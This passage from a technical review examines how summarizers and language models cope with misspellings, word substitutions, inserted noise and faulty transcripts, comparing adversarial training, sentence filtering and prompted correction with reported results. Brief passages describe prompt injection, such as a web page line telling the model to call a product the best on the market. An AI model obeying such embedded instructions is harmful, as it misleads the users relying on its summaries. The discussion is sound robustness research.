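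The cause is that the limit on edits does not measure changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with a task if, for any input, every input with the same correct answer is closer to it than every input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task. The measures used to limit text edits are not aligned. Replacing "government" with either "administration" or "party" changes one word, but only "party" changes the meaning.

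Chen, Ji and Evans found the same problem in language models in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained on the entailment task MNLI with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
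|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.01% | 36.63% | 57.48% |
| | SAFER | 83.81% | 10.61% | 63.33% |
| | Balanced | 84.66% | 25.70% | 34.25% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.74% | 30.86% | 55.86% |
| | SAFER | 86.18% | 10.00% | 67.15% |
| | Balanced | 87.44% | 27.54% | 33.02% |

SAFER made both models much more resistant to synonyms and more likely to overlook antonyms. BERT's clean accuracy fell by only 0.20 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, so a clean test would not have revealed the problem. (Some antonyms don't change the correct answer, so the rates in the last column overstate the number of real errors.)

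The problem can be avoided. A2T, another adversarial training method, cut the synonym attack's success on BERT to 21.67% and left the antonym attack's at 56.51%. The balanced method trains the model to represent a document similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It was less resistant to synonyms than SAFER, but it made both models far better at detecting antonyms.

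Wu and colleagues describe the change from "no injuries" to "no accident" as preserving the meaning, but a consistency loss trained on such pairs would penalize a model for responding differently to the two phrases. A simple test would be to change the number of deaths in an article and check whether the number in the summary changes too. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested their summarizers this way.

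### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing papers differ from each other in too many ways to show what causes a gain or loss in clean scores. A controlled experiment would use one model and one dataset, such as BART and XSum, and change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Kept the same | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Several perturbation strengths | Clean loss, target, layer | Effect of strength |
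| With and without a clean loss, at each strength | Number of updates, perturbation | Effect of the clean loss |
| Substitutions that keep or change the facts | Number and rarity of the new words, rise in the loss | Effect of label errors |
| Fact-changing substitutions with old or corrected references | Documents | The same effect, with identical inputs |
| Attacked copies or second copies of clean documents | Number of updates | Effect of extra training |
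| Gradient perturbations or random ones | Length of the perturbation | Effect of choosing harmful changes |

Controlling for extra training matters because some of the gains on clean text could come from the additional computation. People would have to judge which substitutions change the facts.

Each version would need several training runs. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, five runs per version would give a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference between two versions, small enough to detect a change of 0.4. The researchers should test every model on clean documents, on documents altered by new attacks generated against that model, and on documents whose facts have been changed so that the summary should change too.

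Repeating the comparisons with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 training articles would help to distinguish the theories. If adversarial training works as regularisation, it should improve clean scores most with 2,000 articles. If clean scores fall because there is too little data, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' example, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. If they fall because the model stops relying on features that are useful but easy to attack, the drop should remain even with 200,000 articles, a loss computed on clean inputs and correct references.

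## Large language models and repairing the input instead

DASum and AdvSeq change how a summarizer is fine-tuned. Many developers now skip fine-tuning and prompt a large language model to summarize a document. They may have no training set of documents and reference summaries to augment with attacked copies. If the model's owner sells access without releasing the weights, developers also can't compute the gradients that SummAttacker and AdvGrad need. Developers who have the weights can still train for robustness, as S²R² does with Mistral-7B. Everyone else has to use the model as it is or repair the document before summarizing it.

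A prompted model receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of text, which leaves it open to prompt injection. A web page might contain the line "describe this product as the best on the market", and the model might follow it. BART learned only to turn documents into summaries, so it is unlikely to follow such a line. Training on misspellings and replaced words wouldn't prepare a model for this attack, because the injected line involves neither.

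### Summaries of faulty transcripts

In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in speech recognition and machine translation affect summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version). The model wrote 200-word English summaries of telephone conversations in four languages, working from either accurate translations or machine translations of automatic transcripts.

Coverage in the table is the share of a conversation's most important facts that the summary supports. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the accurate translation supports. G-Eval, an older method, has a language model rate how well a summary agrees with its source. Each cell gives the score with accurate text, then with text that contains errors.

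| Language | Word error rate of transcript | Coverage | Faithfulness | G-Eval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.7% | 0.284 → 0.169 | 0.982 → 0.949 | 0.875 → 0.620 |
| Mandarin | 34.1% | 0.402 → 0.350 | 0.969 → 0.933 | 0.907 → 0.660 |
| Russian | 34.3% | 0.504 → 0.368 | 0.938 → 0.915 | 0.925 → 0.771 |
| Spanish | 22.9% | 0.403 → 0.284 | 0.944 → 0.917 | 0.902 → 0.736 |

Coverage fell by 13% to 40%, while faithfulness barely changed. The paper's text describes coverage as nearly halved, which is roughly accurate only for Arabic. Sung and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds to errors by writing vaguer summaries that are still true.

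That is probably too favourable. The faithfulness score depends on a small entailment model, which correctly rejected only 39.7% of unsupported statements in the paper's check on whole conversations. G-Eval's consistency rating fell by 17% to 29%. One of the Spanish examples also contains plain errors. In the accurate version, a relative called Ernesto has bought a car and is learning to drive, but in the summary of the faulty transcript he is only planning to buy one.

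The choice of score matters in other studies too. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), a language model judge rated summaries of automatic transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average than summaries of human transcripts, while BERTScore showed no significant difference. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of human experts (0.82), so BERTScore probably missed a real loss in quality.

Language models can correct some errors while processing a text. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of systems that transcribe meetings, notes that summarization can compensate for some errors in transcribed words and speaker labels. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) attributes much of the models' tolerance of misspellings to a similar internal correction, though it tested only programming and mathematics. *AI in the Clinical Documentation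 Loop* (2026) studies how bloated medical notes affect the models that read them. The changes it measured in summaries by two Gemma 4 models were all small enough to be due to chance.

### Edits that should change the summary

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, deliberately altered the meaning of radiology reports to test whether language models detect important changes. For example, they changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe", and "no evidence" of inflammation to "cannot exclude". A good summary should reflect both changes.

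Paschali and colleagues replaced up to 16 terms in each of 300 reports, using a dictionary that radiologists had checked. Six language models then summarized the reports for patients, and GPT-5 judged the summaries. The ranges below cover two prompts, one detailed and one a single sentence long.

| Model | Summaries that preserved the unaltered facts | Summaries with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
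| GPT-5-mini | 85–86% | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70–76% | 35–36% |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 67–71% | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Under 50% | 61–66% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | Under 50% | 61–71% |

GPT-5-mini missed 8.1% of changes to disease names, but 21.2% of changes to descriptive words, 22.3% of changes to expressions of certainty and 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms. These rates may be too high, because a program checked the summaries for the exact terms and allowed only for different word forms. A summary that correctly paraphrased "substantial" as "large" could count as a miss.

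The main results include no rates for summaries of unedited reports, so they don't show how much of the unsupported content the edits caused. Much of it may be unrelated to the edits. Paschali and colleagues classified 100 unsupported items in GPT-5-mini's summaries, of which 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't contain and only two were invented diseases. The judgments are also uncertain, since two radiologists agreed with each other no better than they agreed with GPT-5.

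*Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) warns that a language model's summaries of the same document vary considerably, so one summary is not enough to evaluate the model. Paschali and colleagues generated each summary only once, with settings that allow this variation. Some differences between the summaries of original and edited reports would therefore have appeared even if the reports had not been edited.

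GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may miss fewer changes. Still, models that already miss such changes could miss more of them if robustness training made them too invariant.

### Fine-tuning code models on altered instructions

The clearest recent test of training language models on altered text comes from code generation, not summarization. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to write programs from English instructions. Two of the six are the same model at different numerical precision. They altered the instructions with typos, synonyms, back-translation, and changes in capitalization, word form and tense.

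The table shows the average percentage of 161 Python problems that the models solved. The last column is the average drop as a share of each model's clean score.

| Fine-tuning | Clean instructions | Altered instructions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2% |
| On clean instructions | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8% |
| On altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Training on clean instructions raised the score on altered ones by 20.1 points. Altering the training data added only another 0.5 points, less than one problem in the test, and lowered the score on clean instructions by 1.0 point. At those rates, altered training data would produce more correct programs overall only if more than about two thirds of users' instructions contained such changes.

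Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With altered training data, CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points on altered instructions and lost 2.4 on clean ones. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model at the start, fell from 45.2 to 42.4 on altered instructions and from 51.5 to 50.0 on clean ones. Training on typos or on a mixture of alterations significantly reduced the relative drop, but training only on rephrased sentences did not.

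One advantage of these scores over ROUGE is that a model gets no credit for restoring the original words, because a program passes or fails according to what it does. But the instructions are short, so the results may not carry over to long articles.

### Removing inserted text

A developer can clean a faulty document instead of training a model to cope with it. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, removing text that doesn't belong, such as advertisements and links that a program may pick up when extracting an article from a web page.

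One study tested versions of Pegasus with 50 to 500 million parameters on documents that had Python code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences from the web inserted between their sentences. In the main tests, half of the tokens were noise. Some of the summaries were useless. For example, when the noise was code, one model gave 62 XSum articles the summary "All images are copyrighted", which is also the reference summary of 39 training articles.

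The detector uses the summarizer's own encoder. It averages the encoder's final hidden states over each sentence to get a single vector $z$, then computes

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of sentence vectors from the summarizer's training documents, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those of sentence vectors from a broad collection of web pages. Each term is a squared distance that accounts for how widely the vectors vary in each direction. A positive score means the sentence fits the web pages better than the training documents. Subtracting the second distance keeps the detector from flagging sentences that would be unusual in any text.

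Suppose, using invented numbers in one dimension, that news sentences have mean 0 and variance 1, and web sentences have mean 2 and variance 4. A sentence at 0.5 scores 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31, so it looks like news. A line of code at 5 scores 25 − 2.25 = 22.75.

The method deletes every sentence that scores above the 99th percentile for clean documents. It needs no examples of noise or extra training. The table shows some of the ROUGE-1 scores. SAMSum is a collection of chat conversations.

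| Model and dataset | Inserted text | Clean | With noise | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, XSum | Code | 43.35 | 31.54 | 38.72 |
| Small, XSum | Emoji | 43.35 | 31.79 | 42.94 |
| Large, XSum | Code | 48.92 | 47.53 | 48.55 |
| Large, SAMSum | Random sentences | 53.50 | 42.22 | 50.40 |
| Small, CNN/DailyMail | Code | 44.50 | 36.74 | 33.64 |
| Large, CNN/DailyMail | Code | 46.20 | 42.23 | 43.45 |

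The largest drop was 11.8 points, for the small model with code in XSum articles, and the largest recovery was 11.2 points, for the same model with emoji. Larger models are not always more robust, since the largest one lost only 1.4 points to code on XSum but 11.3 to random sentences in chats.

Filtering raised ROUGE-1 in 43 of the 48 combinations of dataset, model size and noise. It clearly lowered the score in two, where the noise was code inserted into CNN/DailyMail articles and the model was small or medium-sized. In the other three, emoji had barely lowered the score, and filtering lowered it by another 0.1 to 0.3 points.

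Krishna and colleagues don't report how filtering affects clean documents, so those three cases are the best available hint. The threshold implies some loss, since 1% of clean sentences lie above it. If such sentences are spread at random, an article of 20 sentences has an 18% chance of losing at least one. The other 82% of these articles would reach the summarizer unchanged, whereas adversarial training can alter the summary of any document. Krishna and colleagues also found that deleting too much is worse than deleting too little. When less than about 70% of the deleted text was noise, summaries usually got worse, even if almost all of the noise was gone.

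The encoder has to run twice, once to find the noise and once on the cleaned document. Discarding the hidden states of the noisy tokens after a single run takes less compute but usually recovers less of the lost performance, because the encoder has already mixed information from the noise into the states of the other tokens.

The method does not suit SummAttacker's changes. A sentence in which "barrister" replaces "attorney" still looks like news, so the detector would probably keep it. If the detector flagged it, the whole sentence and its facts would be deleted. An inserted instruction is a more promising target because it may look as out of place in a news article as a random sentence does, but Krishna and colleagues did not test that.

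### Correcting errors with a prompt

A language model can also correct a text before using it. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robustness of Prompting* on arithmetic, commonsense and logical reasoning, not on summarization. GPT-4o first receives pairs of altered and original questions and writes an instruction for turning the altered version into the original, such as "Correct the spelling errors". The answering model follows this instruction to correct each new question, then answers the corrected version using a second instruction, also written by GPT-4o.

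The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo on six sets of arithmetic problems. Without alterations and with a plain prompt, it scored 84.3%.

| Alteration | Plain prompt | Correction first |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Words replaced with homophones | 72.2% | 81.7% |
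| Irrelevant information added | 58.9% | 74.0% |

Correction worked best as a separate step. When Mu and colleagues asked the model to correct the question and answer it in a single request, the model did worse than with no correction in four of six tests and better in one. An ordinary spelling checker was unreliable. On one set of problems with wrong letters, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while the full method raised accuracy to 95.3%.

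Newer models have less to gain from correcting the input. On a harder set of problems, GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's reasoning models averaged 82.8% on clean questions and 81.5% on questions with wrong letters. Correction brought the average back to 82.8%.

In the paper's abstract, Mu and colleagues claim "only minimal degradation compared to clean input scenarios", but they compared corrected questions with clean questions under a plain prompt. They never ran the method on clean questions, so its effect on them is unknown. They also wrote a separate correction instruction for each kind of alteration, so a developer would need to know in advance what was wrong with the text. The instruction for irrelevant information is to remove details that don't affect the question. An article has no such question, so a model following this instruction could delete facts that belong in the summary.

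Results from scanned newspapers suggest that the risk of damaging nearly correct text depends on the model. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most consistent improvements when they corrected text from character-recognition programs. Qwen3 32B often made the text worse, in one case raising the share of wrong characters from 3.66% to 4.80%.

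Correcting the input used 1.7 to 3.0 times as many tokens as a plain prompt on one set of arithmetic problems. The ratio would probably be higher for summaries. An average CNN/DailyMail article is about 14 times as long as its reference summary, so a model that rewrote the whole article first would generate about 15 times as much text as one that wrote only the summary.

Some repairs take much less computation. A simple table that converts look-alike characters to ordinary letters would undo a homoglyph attack, such as the Cyrillic "n" that Thota and Nilizadeh put in "silicon". The table should carry little risk for text that is entirely in English.

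### Training and repair compared

The table compares the three approaches.

| | Adversarial training (DASum, AdvSeq) | Removing sentences (Krishna and colleagues) | Correcting by prompt (Mu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access required | Weights and training pairs | Encoder states and sample documents | Prompts only |
| Extra cost per document | None after training | One more encoder run | Generating a corrected copy |
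| Alterations tested | Misspellings, replaced words | Inserted code, emoji, links and sentences | Misspellings, look-alikes, homophones, swapped words, irrelevant additions |
| Effect on clean inputs | Small ROUGE gains for AdvSeq | Not reported | Not measured |
| Task | Mostly news summaries | Summaries of news, chats and Reddit posts | Reasoning questions |

AdvSeq makes each training batch take about four times as long, but a developer only has to train the model once. Repair requires extra computation for every document, so training requires relatively less computation as the number of documents grows. Repair is easier to change, since a developer can adjust a threshold or a prompt in minutes and switch it off for sources known to be clean.

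Neither kind of repair works well against fluent substitutions. "Barrister" is a correctly spelled word in a grammatical sentence, so a corrector finds no error to fix. A corrector that did replace unexpected words might change a real "bonfire" to a "wildfire", a mistake that training on attacked documents can also cause. Instructions hidden in a document are a problem for correction as well, because the correcting model also processes them.

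Developers can also combine training with repair. *ACoRN* (2025) trains a small model to extract the useful evidence from a set of documents, some of which are irrelevant or contain false statements. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then uses the small model's short summary to answer a question. A developer could put such a small model in front of a commercial one without access to the commercial model's weights. However, ACoRN measures the accuracy of the answers, not the quality of a summary for a human reader.

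None of these studies compares adversarial training, sentence removal and prompted correction on the same summarization test. Krishna and colleagues mention Chen and colleagues' work on misspellings as contemporary research but don't test DASum, and neither team tested the other's kind of noise. It is therefore unknown whether DASum would handle inserted code, or whether ordinary BART with a good spelling corrector would match DASum on misspelled Gigaword sentences. The studies also don't show whether a current language model needs either form of help to summarize a misspelled news article. Testing that would require scoring the model on clean, misspelled and corrected versions of the same articles, with several summaries of each.
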